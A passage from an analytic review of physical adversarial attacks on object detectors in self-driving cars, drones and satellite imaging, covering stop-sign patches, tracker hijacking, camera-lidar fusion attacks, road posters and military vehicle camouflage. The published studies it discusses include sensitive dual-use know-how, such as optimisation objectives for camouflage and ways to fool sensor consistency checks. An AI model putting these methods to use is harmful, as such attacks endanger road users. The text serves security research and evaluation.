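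A car has to detect a stop sign while it still has room to brake. At speed v and deceleration a, it needs a distance of v² / (2a) to stop. Under hard braking at 6 m/s², that is about 10 metres from 25 mph, 15 metres from 30 mph and 20 metres from 35 mph. If the tracker has registered the sign by the time the car is that far from the line, the car can still stop there, and a few missed frames make no difference.

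### Five attacks without a missed stop

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether three published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. The attacks were RP2 (2018), SIB (2019) and FTE (2022). No source code was available, so they rebuilt two of the attacks and printed the third from images its developers had shared.

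They put full-size printed signs beside a real road and filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4. For each of nine distance ranges, they measured how often the detector missed the sign. In a driving simulator, a car then approached a stop sign ten times at each of three speeds. In each frame, their software randomly deleted the sign from the list of detections at the miss rate measured for that distance. The car's tracker, planner and controller worked from the altered list. This is a closed-loop test, meaning the car's reactions change what its camera sees next.

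The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign, averaged over the nine ranges. Wang and colleagues report the figures for the attacked signs as success rates. The figures for the ordinary sign are 100% minus the detection rates they report.

| Attack and detector | Ordinary sign missed | Attacked sign missed | Stop-sign violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0% |
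| SIB, YOLOv3 | 44.5% | 53.1% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 44.5% | 53.3% | 0% |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| SIB, Faster R-CNN | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

The car never crossed the stop line. Wang and colleagues found that the tracker always picked up the sign before the car reached its braking point, because the attacks were weak just before that point. SIB, for example, hid the sign from YOLOv3 completely beyond 25 metres. But between 20 and 15 metres, just before a car at 30 mph has to brake, YOLOv3 still detected the sign in 90.4% of frames.

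The first column shows a second reason, which the paper doesn't discuss. Much of the apparent success came from distances at which the detector couldn't find an ordinary sign either. YOLOv2 found no ordinary sign beyond 20 metres, so RP2's scores of almost 100% in five of the nine ranges didn't require the attack to have any effect. Between 20 and 10 metres, YOLOv2 found the attacked sign slightly more often than the ordinary one.

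The zero for YOLOv2 is also hard to explain at the highest speed. A car at 35 mph has to start braking about 20 metres from the line, before YOLOv2 can detect even an ordinary sign. In their later experiments, Wang and colleagues leave out YOLOv2 at 30 and 35 mph, saying they kept only the cases in which the car always stopped for an ordinary sign. But their first results reported that a car using YOLOv2 always stopped for an ordinary sign at every speed tested.

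Other settings produced violations even with the original attacks. With FTE on YOLOv5, violations occurred in 18% of runs on average when the researchers varied the tracker's settings and the braking at 35 mph. All of these occurred with gentle braking of 3.4 m/s², which increases the stopping distance to 36 metres. Some may not be due to the attack, because YOLOv5 found even an ordinary sign in only 25% of frames between 40 and 35 metres. The paper doesn't report how often the gently braking car ran an ordinary sign.

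Pedestrians were at greater risk. The simulated car hit the wearer of Xu and colleagues' adversarial T-shirt, described earlier, in 47% of runs, and in 60% to 100% of runs at 35 mph, depending on the detector. This test also lacked a control, which here would be a pedestrian in ordinary clothes. The finding that attacks had no effect on the car's driving therefore holds for stop signs under one set of conditions, not for physical attacks in general.

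### Concentrating the attack before the braking point

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks in a method called SysAdv, which changes the distances for which the optimiser trains the pattern but keeps the same loss function.

Earlier attacks trained on all sign sizes equally often, but a car approaching a sign records more frames of it at small sizes than at large ones. The sign's width in pixels, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at a constant speed the number of frames at a given size is proportional to 1/s². SysAdv therefore draws training sizes with probability proportional to 1/s².

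A sign that is 25 pixels wide at 30 metres is 50 pixels wide at 15 metres and 200 pixels wide at 3.75 metres. Its width is between 25 and 50 pixels for 57% of this approach, but sampling widths uniformly would put only 14% of the training examples in that range.

The second change limits training to the distances that can affect the outcome. The near limit is the braking distance, because a car that first detects the sign after that point can't stop in time. The far limit is the distance at which the detector begins to find an ordinary sign. Between these limits, the average success rate of the three redesigned attacks rose from 31% to 69%. The table shows how often the car then ran the stop sign in ten runs of each combination. The original attacks had caused no violations in any combination.

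| Redesigned attack | 25 mph | 30 mph | 35 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| RP2, YOLOv2 | 100% | left out | left out |
| FTE, YOLOv3 | 40% | 100% | left out |
| FTE, YOLOv5 | 10% | 80% | 100% |

With both changes, violations occurred in 72% of runs on average, up from zero, so the paper's claim that violations increase "by around 70%" refers to percentage points. The new size distribution alone produced violations in 20% of runs on average, and the new distance limits alone in 28%.

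Higher speeds favoured the attacker because a fast car has to detect the sign from further away, where it looks small and is easier to hide. At 25 mph, the redesigned attack on YOLOv5 succeeded in only 4% of frames between 15 and 10 metres, and the car always stopped. Even the 10% in the table required an additional smoothness penalty.

These results come from a white-box attacker and a single software pipeline, on one simulated map in sunshine. The simulator decided separately for each frame whether to delete the sign. In real footage, misses and detections tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike. Long runs of misses help the attacker because the tracker deletes existing tracks, but long runs of detections help the car because the tracker creates new ones, so it is unclear which way treating each frame separately biases the results. Wang and colleagues say the effect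 on real vehicles remains unknown.

Later work has adopted closed-loop testing. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the zero-violation result as a main reason for testing on physical hardware, and *MetAdv* (2025) presents a platform that connects simulated attacks to real vehicles. *AD²* (2026) compares end-to-end driving systems with and without attacks in a closed loop. These systems use one large model to compute driving commands from camera images. They may lack a separate tracker to filter out brief errors, so results from modular pipelines don't necessarily apply to them.

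### Turning the tracker against the car

A tracker compensates for brief errors by relying on its own predictions, and Jia and colleagues exploit this in a method they call tracker hijacking. In the first attacked frame, a patch hides the real box and creates a similar one slightly to the side. The tracker matches the false box to the existing track and estimates that the object is moving sideways. After that, the patch only has to keep the real box hidden until the track has drifted far enough away.

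In an invented example, a tracked car has a box 100 pixels wide at horizontal position 600, and the tracker matches boxes with an IoU of at least 0.3.

| Frame | Detector reports | Tracker expected the car at | IoU of the real box with that position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false box at 640 | 600 | 1.00 |
| 2 | nothing | 650 | 0.33 |
| 3 | real box at 600 | 670 | 0.18 |

After frame 1, the tracker moves its estimate to 630 and assigns the car a speed of 20 pixels per frame. If the real box came back in frame 2, the tracker would still match it to the old track and the attack would fail. By frame 3, the overlap is too small for a match. The tracker then keeps a ghost car moving sideways for up to 60 frames, and it takes six frames to create a new track for the real car.

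Jia and colleagues tested the attack digitally with YOLOv3 on 20 video clips. It needed two or three attacked frames on average. With three, it succeeded nearly every time, while an ordinary hiding attack succeeded in at most about 25% of cases. An attack counted as successful if the real object no longer matched any existing track when the attack ended, so the test measured tracking errors but not their effect on driving.

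They describe two possible consequences. A patch on a parked car could make it appear to pull out, and an approaching car might brake sharply for a false obstacle that lasts two seconds. A patch on the car ahead could make that car appear to leave the lane. The second scenario is less convincing, because the car ahead would be missing for only 0.2 seconds after the attack. At 30 mph, the following car covers 2.7 metres in that time, and the car ahead is usually moving too. For a collision, the gap would have to be very small already, or the attacker would have to repeat the attack.

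*FlyTrap* (2025) demonstrated an attack on tracking using real drones rather than cars. Umbrellas printed with a pattern draw a camera drone closer to the person it is following. As the drone approaches, its camera image changes, so its own movement is part of the attack. In the demonstrations, the attack led to the capture or crash of commercial drones. The researchers tested three models without access to their software.

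### Four cars on a car park roof

A year after the simulation study, much of the same group tested four commercial car models from 2023 and 2024, which they borrowed or rented, in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024). They computed RP2, SIB and FTE patterns on two surrogate detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and put the printed signs on the roof of a car park. They then drove each car past each sign three times at 5 mph.

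Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign. An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign to the driver when it should have.

| Car | Sign | Keeps a detected sign stored for 60 seconds | Combinations that hid the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | stop | no | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | stop | yes | 2 of 6 |
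| C2 | 25 mph limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph limit | yes | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph limit | yes | 0 of 6 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack never worked. The other two, RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN and SIB computed on YOLOv5, hid the stop sign from C2 on all three drives. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with the average of 51.6% that the papers introducing the three attacks had reported for transfer to other models. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, and its developers had reported fooling an unnamed commercial car, but it failed against all four cars in this test.

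The two overall figures measure different things, because the older papers mostly averaged over frames, whereas Wang and colleagues scored a whole drive past the sign. The samples are also small. Three successes out of three could come from a true success rate as low as 37%, and three failures from one as high as 63%. Wang and colleagues say that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but "at least" is unjustified. Their calculation includes a fifth brand, which they didn't test, to keep the cars anonymous. It also counts every car those brands sold, not just the tested models.

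The test shows whether a car displays a sign. Failing to display it is closer to a driving error than a poor detector score is, but it is not itself a driving error. None of the cars had to brake automatically for the sign, and a driver who saw it could still have stopped.

### Signs stored until the car has passed them

Wang and colleagues noticed that once C2 had detected a stop sign, it kept displaying the sign until it had driven past. They then showed each stationary car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and drove the car past where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted as if the sign were there. The researchers call this spatial memorisation. A tracker typically deletes an object within three seconds of losing it, but these cars kept the sign until they had driven past its position, however long that took.

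This design makes a sign harder to hide, because a single successful detection on the approach can be enough to store it. It also makes a false sign easier to create, for the same reason. If the approach consists of m separate moments at which the car could store a sign, and the attack succeeds with probability pᵢ at moment i, independently of the others, then

P(sign stays hidden) = p₁ · p₂ · … · pₘ

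P(false sign gets stored) = 1 − (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pₘ)

Suppose there are 20 such moments. An attack that hides the sign with probability 0.9 each time succeeds overall with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. An attack that creates a false sign with probability 0.1 each time succeeds overall with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. To reach 90% overall, the hiding attack would need a success rate of 99.5% at each moment, but the appearing attack would need only 11%.

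Wang and colleagues applied a version of these formulas to success rates they measured with printed signs, averaging over several speeds and storage times. When the attacker had full access to the detector, the average success rate of RP2's hiding attack fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, FTE's from 47.5% to 5.2% and SIB's from 87.1% to 45.1%. SIB's appearing attack looked much weaker than its hiding attack in a frame-by-frame comparison, but it succeeded 87.6% of the time when storage was included.

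### Why the moments are not independent

Two neighbouring frames show the same print in the same light from almost the same place, so if the pattern works in one, it will probably work in the next. In the extreme case, the attack works either at every moment of an approach or at none, so 20 chances count as one. In an intermediate case, the 20 moments might form four blocks of five, with the same result throughout each block.

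| Attack | 20 independent moments | Four blocks of five | One block of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, 0.9 per moment | 12% | 66% | 90% |
| Creating, 0.1 per moment | 88% | 34% | 10% |

The independent calculation can therefore exaggerate the difference between the two attacks and, in the extreme case, reverse their order. The car park results suggest strong dependence, because every combination either worked on all three drives or failed on all three, as expected if the pattern, the car and the light largely determine the outcome.

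Success rates also change with distance, which has the opposite effect. A hiding attack that always succeeds at 18 of the 20 moments and always fails at the other two averages 0.9 but never hides the sign throughout the approach. An appearing attack that always works at two of the 20 moments and never at the others averages only 0.1 but succeeds on every approach. In the distance tests, RP2 succeeded in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 10 and 5 metres.

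Storage can't be the whole reason the attacks failed on commercial cars. C1 does not store signs but resisted all six attacks, while C2 stores them and was the only car the attacks fooled. The cars' detectors may differ too much from the surrogates. The test's low speed may also have helped the three cars that store signs. A car takes 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so at the lower speed it has about five times as many chances to detect and store the sign.

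### Other tests on production cars

An older test was more favourable to the attacker. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tried to make a production car misread speed limits. They generated about 1,500 altered signs, displayed them on a television screen in front of a camera, and kept about 100 that fooled a second classifier from over 90% of the viewing positions. They then chose some of these by hand, printed them at full size and drove the car past them on a test track at 30 to 70 km/h.

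About 40% of the printed signs fooled the car, and those signs worked on almost every lap. The researchers counted a sign as a success if the car reported the false speed limit or if its sign recognition froze for about a minute. They counted a sign that the car ignored as a failure, although that is the goal of a hiding attack.

The 40% describes the best candidates from a large pool, whereas the 6.67% averages over every combination tested. An attacker who can rent the target car model and try many signs needs only one that works, so the 40% better indicates what that attacker could achieve. Someone who has to put up a sign without testing it, for cars of unknown makes, has a chance of success closer to 6.67%. However, Morgulis and colleagues tested only one car, and results from its 2019 software are weak evidence about current models.

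More recent evidence fits the prediction that creating a sign is easier than hiding one. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or graffiti but that detectors report as traffic signs. An attacker could put such a picture on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign. The attack succeeded in 83.3% of physical tests on average, and in 97% of tests on the sign-recognition systems of two leading car brands.

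Ma and colleagues also ran driving simulations, in which their pictures caused an unnecessary emergency stop every time. The older appearing attacks they used for comparison never caused one, even though some had fooled detectors part of the time. The simulated car probably required several consistent detections before it braked, as an ordinary tracker does, because otherwise the weaker attacks should have caused some stops too. How easily a false sign causes a driving error therefore depends on whether the car stores isolated detections or filters them out.

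### Attacks on public roads

None of these studies reports a confirmed malicious use of an adversarial pattern against a vehicle on a public road. Researchers carried out all the successful attacks described, in simulators, on test tracks or at other controlled sites. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) mentions a fatal crash in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber vehicle hit a pedestrian. It cites both as examples of vision systems that were not robust enough, not as attacks.

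Someone may have tried such an attack even though none has been confirmed, because a driver can't tell whether a printed pattern or something else made the car miss a sign. To find out, investigators would need either the camera footage from the approach and access to the detector, or the printed sign itself and an identical car to drive past it.

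## Detectors that use several cameras, lidar or radar

Most of the attacks described so far target a detector that processes one camera image at a time. A driving system must also locate each object on the road, so many vehicles combine several cameras or add other sensors.

### From flat images to a map of the road

A camera records the direction of an object but not its distance. Camera-only systems have to infer the distance, and many do this by merging the images from all sides of the vehicle into a bird's-eye view (BEV), a grid of the ground seen from above in which each cell holds numbers describing what is there. One common model, BEVDet, estimates the depth of each pixel and moves the image features to the matching cell. Another, BEVFormer, starts from each cell and looks up the points in the images where that cell should appear.

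Lidar measures distance directly by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. If an echo returns after time t, the surface is at a distance of c · t / 2, where c is the speed of light, so a delay of 100 nanoseconds means 15 metres. The measured points form a point cloud. Radar measures distance similarly, using radio waves. It also measures speed and works well in fog and rain, but it gives a much coarser picture.

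Fusion combines information from several sensors. In early fusion, a network receives raw data or low-level features from all the sensors and detects objects from the combined input. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and software matches their results, for example by projecting the lidar's boxes into the camera image and measuring how much they overlap with the camera's boxes. Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, use late fusion with fixed rules.

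### What a printed pattern changes

A printed pattern changes an object's colours but not its shape, so the laser pulses take just as long to return. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the reason stickers barely affect lidar. The ink may change how strongly the surface reflects the laser, which some lidar detectors also use, but the measured points still trace the object's outline.

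Whether the whole system still finds the object depends on the fusion rule. Suppose a camouflage hides a car from the camera in 90% of frames, and the lidar misses the car in 5%. Elsewhere, a pattern makes the camera report a false car in 50% of frames, and the lidar reports one there in 1%. If the sensors' errors are independent, two simple rules give these results:

| The system reports an object if | Real car missed | False car reported |
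|---|---|---|
| either sensor detects it | 4.5% | 50.5% |
| both sensors detect it | 90.5% | 0.5% |

Each rule protects against one attack but leaves the system open to the other. Real systems often weigh the sensors less rigidly. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* assumes that an error gets through fusion only if it dominates the combined result.

### When the camera outweighs the lidar

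A detector that combines sensors can fail even if its lidar data still show the target clearly. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) designed a textured object to sit on a car's roof and hide the car from a detector called MMF. MMF projects image features into three-dimensional space and merges them with lidar features. They optimised one object for all the cars in a dataset and rendered it consistently into both the images and the point clouds.

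To find out which sensor was responsible, they also optimised the object against one sensor's branch of the network at a time, while still showing it to both sensors. Attacking the lidar branch had very little effect, but attacking the image branch was much more effective. Adding the camera made the detector more vulnerable than it was with lidar alone.

The object also made the detector report false cars far from the object itself. The detector can match a pixel on the object with a lidar point well behind it, which places the misleading image features at that point. Training the detector on attacked examples helped it find the hidden cars again, but did much less against these distant false cars.

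All of this was done in simulation, by inserting objects into recorded driving data. The main success rate counted a car as hidden if no predicted box overlapped it with an IoU above 0.7, so the detector may have found some of the "hidden" cars but misplaced their boxes.

### Shapes that mislead both sensors

Cao and colleagues attacked camera and lidar together by changing an object's shape, which affects both the image and the point cloud. They took a digital model of an ordinary object, such as a traffic cone, and moved the corners of its surface mesh by up to 2 centimetres in each dimension. The optimiser minimised the sum of the two detectors' confidences plus a term that kept the surface smooth enough to print.

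Lidar detectors commonly group points into cells, and a point is either inside a cell or outside it, so a small movement of the surface usually produces no gradient. For the lidar part of their attack, Cao and colleagues therefore replaced this yes-or-no test with a smooth approximation.

The tests paired two Apollo lidar models with Apollo's camera model or YOLOv3, using 100 recorded road scenes for each type of object. An attack counted as a success only if both detectors missed the object, which would defeat any rule for combining their results. It succeeded in every scene with a cone or a bench, and in 91% to 97% of scenes with a child's toy car. The detectors had found the unaltered objects in all of these scenes. Random dents of a similar size hid the cone in only 8% of scenes, so the optimised shape caused most of the effect.

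The physical evidence is narrower. On a real road, a vehicle with a lidar drove past a 75-centimetre cube. An older Apollo lidar model detected an ordinary cube in 84 of 99 frames and the adversarial one in only 1 of 108. This test had no camera because the researchers lost access to the vehicle before they could add one. They instead tested both sensors on a miniature road, using a phone camera, a smaller lidar and a cone at 1:6.67 scale. Both detectors missed the adversarial cone at 18 of 20 positions, while the system found the ordinary cone at 19.

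In a driving simulator, a car running Apollo hit the adversarial cone in all 100 runs and never hit the ordinary one. Unlike the original stop-sign attacks in the previous section, the adversarial cone stayed hidden in more than 95% of tests at distances from 5 to 35 metres, which left a tracker few detections to use.

The attacker knew the models, but shapes computed for one combination of detectors also worked on others about 75% of the time. The attack didn't target radar, so a car with radar-based emergency braking might still stop. Khan and colleagues cite a 2024 study that used physical objects to interfere with camera, lidar and radar at once.

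### Removing points from the lidar

A lidar removal attack interferes with the sensor's measurements without changing the object. The attacker aims laser pulses at the sensor so that it records false echoes in place of the real ones. The points on an obstacle then move elsewhere or disappear, so the detector has nothing to recognise. Unlike a printed pattern, this method requires active equipment aimed at the sensor during the attack.

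Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Triggers, Visible Threats!*, list three studies of laser attacks that hide objects from lidar, published between 2021 and 2023. Khan and colleagues report that one of them, PLA-LiDAR, was evaluated on recordings from KITTI, a standard driving dataset, without a driving simulator, and that it proposes sensor fusion as a defence. Fusion could help because the laser doesn't hide the obstacle from a camera, but a system that requires both sensors to agree would still miss it.

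*How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* notes that attackers who inject false objects into lidar data can control only a limited number of points within a narrow angle, and that newer lidars have countermeasures. Results from an older sensor may therefore not apply to a current one.

### Camouflage aimed at the bird's-eye view

Many vehicles have no lidar, so an attacker only has to mislead the cameras. BEVCA (Lyu et al., October 2026) computes a camouflage for this case. It optimises the texture similarly to earlier vehicle camouflage methods, but it renders the car consistently for six cameras and attacks the BEV grid instead of the detector's scores.

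For each scene, Lyu and colleagues compute the grid twice, once with the camouflaged car and once without any car. The optimiser then minimises

L = average over cells near the car of |B_camouflaged − B_empty|

where B stands for the features in the grid. When L is small, the model represents the car's location much like empty road. This should disrupt any later step that uses the same grid, whether it draws boxes or marks which cells contain a vehicle.

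The attack had little effect unless it restricted the average to nearby cells. Averaging over the whole grid lowered BEVFormer's AP only from 0.618 to 0.612, while the restricted average lowered it to 0.191. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to the car taking up only about 3% of the grid, which lets irrelevant cells dominate the gradient. The true share is probably much smaller, because BEVFormer's grid extends about 51 metres in each direction and a 9-square-metre car would take up less than 0.1% of that area.

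The camouflage was computed on BEVFormer-base and tested on other models in the CARLA simulator. The same group's earlier camouflage, CNCA, was designed for ordinary detectors.

| Model | Measure | Ordinary paint | CNCA | BEVCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVFormer-base | AP | 0.618 | 0.567 | 0.191 |
| BEVFormer-small | AP | 0.721 | 0.626 | 0.285 |
| BEVFormer-tiny | AP | 0.514 | 0.404 | 0.381 |
| Lift-Splat-Shoot | IoU of vehicle area | 0.509 | 0.306 | 0.253 |
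| Cross View Transformer | IoU of vehicle area | 0.609 | 0.401 | 0.307 |

BEVCA was the strongest on every model, though only slightly on BEVFormer-tiny. The comparison favours it because Lyu and colleagues didn't recompute the older textures for BEV models. The results varied greatly with the car's position. BEVFormer-base scored 0.001 in one position 40 metres away and 0.641 in another at 15 metres, where the camouflage apparently had no effect.

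In the full-size Audi test described earlier, the attack succeeded in 42% to 64% of trials on four models, compared with 29% to 43% for CNCA. It fooled models including BEVDet, which the attacker had not used, so it transferred beyond the BEVFormer family. However, a detection counted only if its IoU with the true box reached 0.5. A box of the right size but shifted 1.7 metres along the length of a 4.9-metre car has an IoU of 0.48 and would count as a miss. Camera-only systems can easily misjudge distance by that much, so in some of the successful trials the detector may still have reported the car, but in the wrong place.

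### Road patterns that look like obstacles

Wang and colleagues attacked camera-only systems to make them report vehicles that are not there. Their method, AdvRoad, produces 2-by-4-metre posters that look like asphalt and lie flat on the road. One network generates the posters, and a second, trained on more than 2,000 drone photographs of roads, assesses whether they look real. The first network is trained to produce posters that pass this test and make the detector place a box on them. A further stage adjusts the poster to the particular scene.

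They inserted posters digitally, 7 to 10 metres in front of or behind the car. An attack succeeded if the detector reported an object within 2 metres of the poster's centre. These are the results for three detectors that use the same image network, ResNet-50:

| Detector | Random poster | Photograph of a vehicle | AdvRoad |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | 8.0% | 30.4% | 62.6% |
| BEVDet4D | 3.4% | 45.1% | 49.1% |
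| BEVFormer | 1.4% | 6.3% | 44.5% |

On BEVDet4D, a flat photograph of a vehicle did almost as well as the optimised poster. AdvRoad's main advantage there is that drivers are less likely to notice it. The tests accepted detections with a confidence as low as 0.1, which makes it easier to create a false object.

The headline figures apply only if the attacker can optimise a poster for the exact scene in the camera's view. Without that stage, the success rate against BEVDet fell from 62.6% to 23.4%, which is probably closer to what a poster printed in advance would achieve. The posters also transferred poorly between models. Some computed on BEVFormer succeeded in only 2.4% of trials on BEVDet models, barely above the 1.2% to 1.5% recorded with no poster.

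For the physical test, Wang and colleagues trained a detector for their own camera and printed a poster on banner fabric. The poster created a false object in 49.4% of 344 trials in sunlight, 28.3% of 276 in shade and 19.5% of 292 indoors. The success rate was 40.2% when the poster was wrinkled and 43.8% when it was partly covered, both higher than in shade or indoors. The researchers report no printed control and didn't test whether a vehicle would brake. A tracker that needs several detections in a row might ignore an object that appears in only half the frames.

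### What researchers have tested

Khan and colleagues' April 2026 review covers 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven target systems that combine sensors (sensor fusion), and most of the rest attack a camera, a lidar or a radar alone. Four of the seven interfere with more than one sensor, but one of those four studies concerns the vehicle's estimate of its own position rather than object detection. Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests. Sixteen propose fusion as a defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack they study.

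In the same review, Khan and colleagues also propose creating a false pedestrian by projecting infrared light at the camera while injecting false points into the lidar. The evidence for this attack is much weaker than the survey because they simulated its effects without building the equipment. They pasted a picture of a real pedestrian into a KITTI image and added a matching cluster of points to the lidar data. The model, PointPillars, reported a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74.

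The paper concludes that current redundancy checks are insufficient, but its experiment can't show this. It calls PointPillars a fusion model, yet elsewhere lists it among the methods that process lidar data alone. If the experiment used the standard version, the pasted picture had no influence, and the test shows only that a lidar detector recognises points arranged like a pedestrian.

### Checking one sensor against another

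A consistency check looks for contradictions between sensors instead of only merging their results. If the camera reports a car where the lidar detects only flat road, the system can treat the detection as suspicious. This should expose an AdvRoad poster, which has no height. It could also expose a camouflaged car, because the lidar would still detect a large solid object. A lidar removal attack could be caught the same way, because the camera would still show the obstacle.

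The check can't help if both sensors make the same mistake. Cao and colleagues' cone, for example, makes both detectors report an empty road. An attacker can also make false data agree with real data. A camera places a point with coordinates (x, y, z) at (f · x / z, f · y / z) in the image, where z is the distance and f the focal length. Doubling all three coordinates leaves the image position unchanged. False lidar points behind a real car can therefore fall inside that car's box in the image and pass a check that only compares image positions. Khan and colleagues describe a 2022 "frustum attack" that exploits this.

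Sensors also disagree without any attack. In Cao and colleagues' road test, the lidar model missed the ordinary cube in 15 of 99 frames. A system that accepted only objects confirmed by both sensors would have ignored a real obstacle in at least those frames, while one that raised an alarm at every disagreement would have done so whenever only the camera detected the cube.

The designer must then decide how the car should respond to an alarm. If it brakes whenever the sensors disagree, a poster on the road can still stop it, even though the check correctly flagged the object as doubtful. Slowing down while the sensors collect more frames would reduce the danger of a sudden stop, but an attacker could still disrupt traffic.

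## Hiding military targets from drones and satellites

Drones and satellites view a target from above, where it may point in any direction and fill very few pixels, whereas a car's camera views a stop sign at close range and from a predictable direction. With a camera whose focal length is 1,000 pixels, a car 4.5 metres long spans 112 pixels from a height of 40 metres and 37 pixels from 122 metres (400 feet). In a satellite image with a resolution of 30 centimetres per pixel, the same car spans 15 pixels.

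In military use, the side that attacks the detector is usually trying to avoid being attacked itself, so "hiding side" and "searching side" are clearer terms than "attacker" and "defender". The searching side chooses the viewing height and the sensor, and can switch from an ordinary camera to infrared, which records heat, or to radar. It keeps its models secret and can retrain them once it notices a trick. Often a person has to confirm a target before anyone fires at it.

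### Patches on parked aircraft

Armies usually hide equipment under nets, but a net large enough for an aircraft is hard to put up quickly and may leave a recognisable outline. In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tested whether a small patch could hide aircraft from a detector instead. They used Thys and colleagues' method against YOLOv2, with 2,200 overhead images of aircraft for training and 850 for testing. They rotated the patch through all 360 degrees during training because aircraft seen from above can face any direction.

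The AP without a patch is 100 by definition, as in several earlier tests.

| Patch | Share of the aircraft's box | AP, random noise | AP, optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on the aircraft | 4% | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| Small, on the aircraft | 1% | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 4% | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The small patch is the more convincing result, because noise of the same size had almost no effect. On an airliner with a bounding box 40 metres square, though, the patch would still be 4 metres wide. A less colourful version was much weaker, and splitting the patch in two did not help.

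The patch beside the aircraft would be the easiest to use, but it was far less effective. All of these tests were digital. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to have a similar effect, citing experiments with printed patches on people.

### Cars photographed from 40 and 60 metres

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed their patterns. One was a sheet of 119 by 84 centimetres for the roof of a car. The other was a set of three strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, laid on the ground around the car. The strips don't require altering the car, but they protect it only while it is parked inside them.

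The detector was a YOLOv3 model retrained on overhead images of cars. In the published examples, roof patches lowered the objectness scores of two cars from above 0.9 to 0.315 and 0.396, and the strips lowered that of a third from 0.914 to 0.288. All three scores fell below the threshold of 0.5. These examples show that a printed pattern can hide a car from above, but they don't show how often it does.

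Their main measure is the average percentage drop in objectness. This can be large even when the detector still reports the car, as it does when objectness falls 45%, from 0.95 to 0.52.

The hiding side also had an unusual advantage, because Du and colleagues knew the model completely and trained each pattern on photographs of the place where they would use it. They used 780 photographs of a side street, taken from a building at 40 metres, and 500 of a car park, taken from a drone at 60 metres. An army could train patterns this way for its own depot, but hardly for a convoy. Woo and Lee's printed results cover the same designs and heights and may come from this study, so they probably don't confirm it independently.

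Du and colleagues present their findings as a threat to satellite image analysis, and they simulated weather and seasons for that purpose. But in an image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres, the roof patch would be about 4 by 3 pixels.

### Repainting or reshaping the vehicle

A pattern over the whole vehicle gives the camera more to record. In *Texture- and Shape-Based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (2024), Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues asked how much of the pattern's effect remains if soldiers have to apply it with limited equipment. They restricted the pattern to blocks of about 15 centimetres and five colours taken from the background, and left windows and certain other parts uncovered. They also tried bending the bodywork outwards.

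They optimised the designs with a differentiable renderer, as in the camouflage methods for cars, then tested them in Blender, which produces more realistic images. In calculating their success rate, they subtracted vehicles that the detector found only after the change.

| Change to the vehicle | First renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted texture | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Unrestricted texture, windows etc. clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
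| Blocks in five colours, windows etc. clear | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random blocks in five colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
| New shape only | 89.8% | 78.9% |
| New shape, blocks in five colours | 89.3% | 77.9% |

Yeghiazaryan and colleagues conclude that more practical designs work less well. In Blender, the whole loss came from leaving the windows clear, and using coarse blocks and fixed colours did not reduce effectiveness further. They also describe shape changes as less effective than textures, but in Blender the new shape worked better than the unrestricted texture. Changing the shape is the least practical option because the deformation has to be large.

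The random blocks are relevant to the striped trucks discussed below because this unoptimised paint still hid about a fifth of the vehicles in Blender.

These figures come entirely from rendered images, and the detectors were weak. Trained on synthetic pictures, they reached an AP of only 50% to 63% on real photographs, while the same designs trained on real photographs exceeded 80%.

### A jeep filmed from a drone

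RAND, an American research organisation that advises the military, took a more sceptical view. In *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues drove a jeep through a remote desert site while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They computed adversarial patches with full knowledge of the three detectors, printed them, and put them on the jeep and along its route.

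In digital tests, the patches cut detection to nearly zero. In the field, they had no effect above about 100 feet (30 metres), where the camera no longer showed the patterns clearly. Even below that height, the published examples show detectors reporting the jeep as two objects, which would still draw an operator's attention. According to the 2022 paper mentioned earlier, apparently about the same flights, the patches did not work as intended in any frame.

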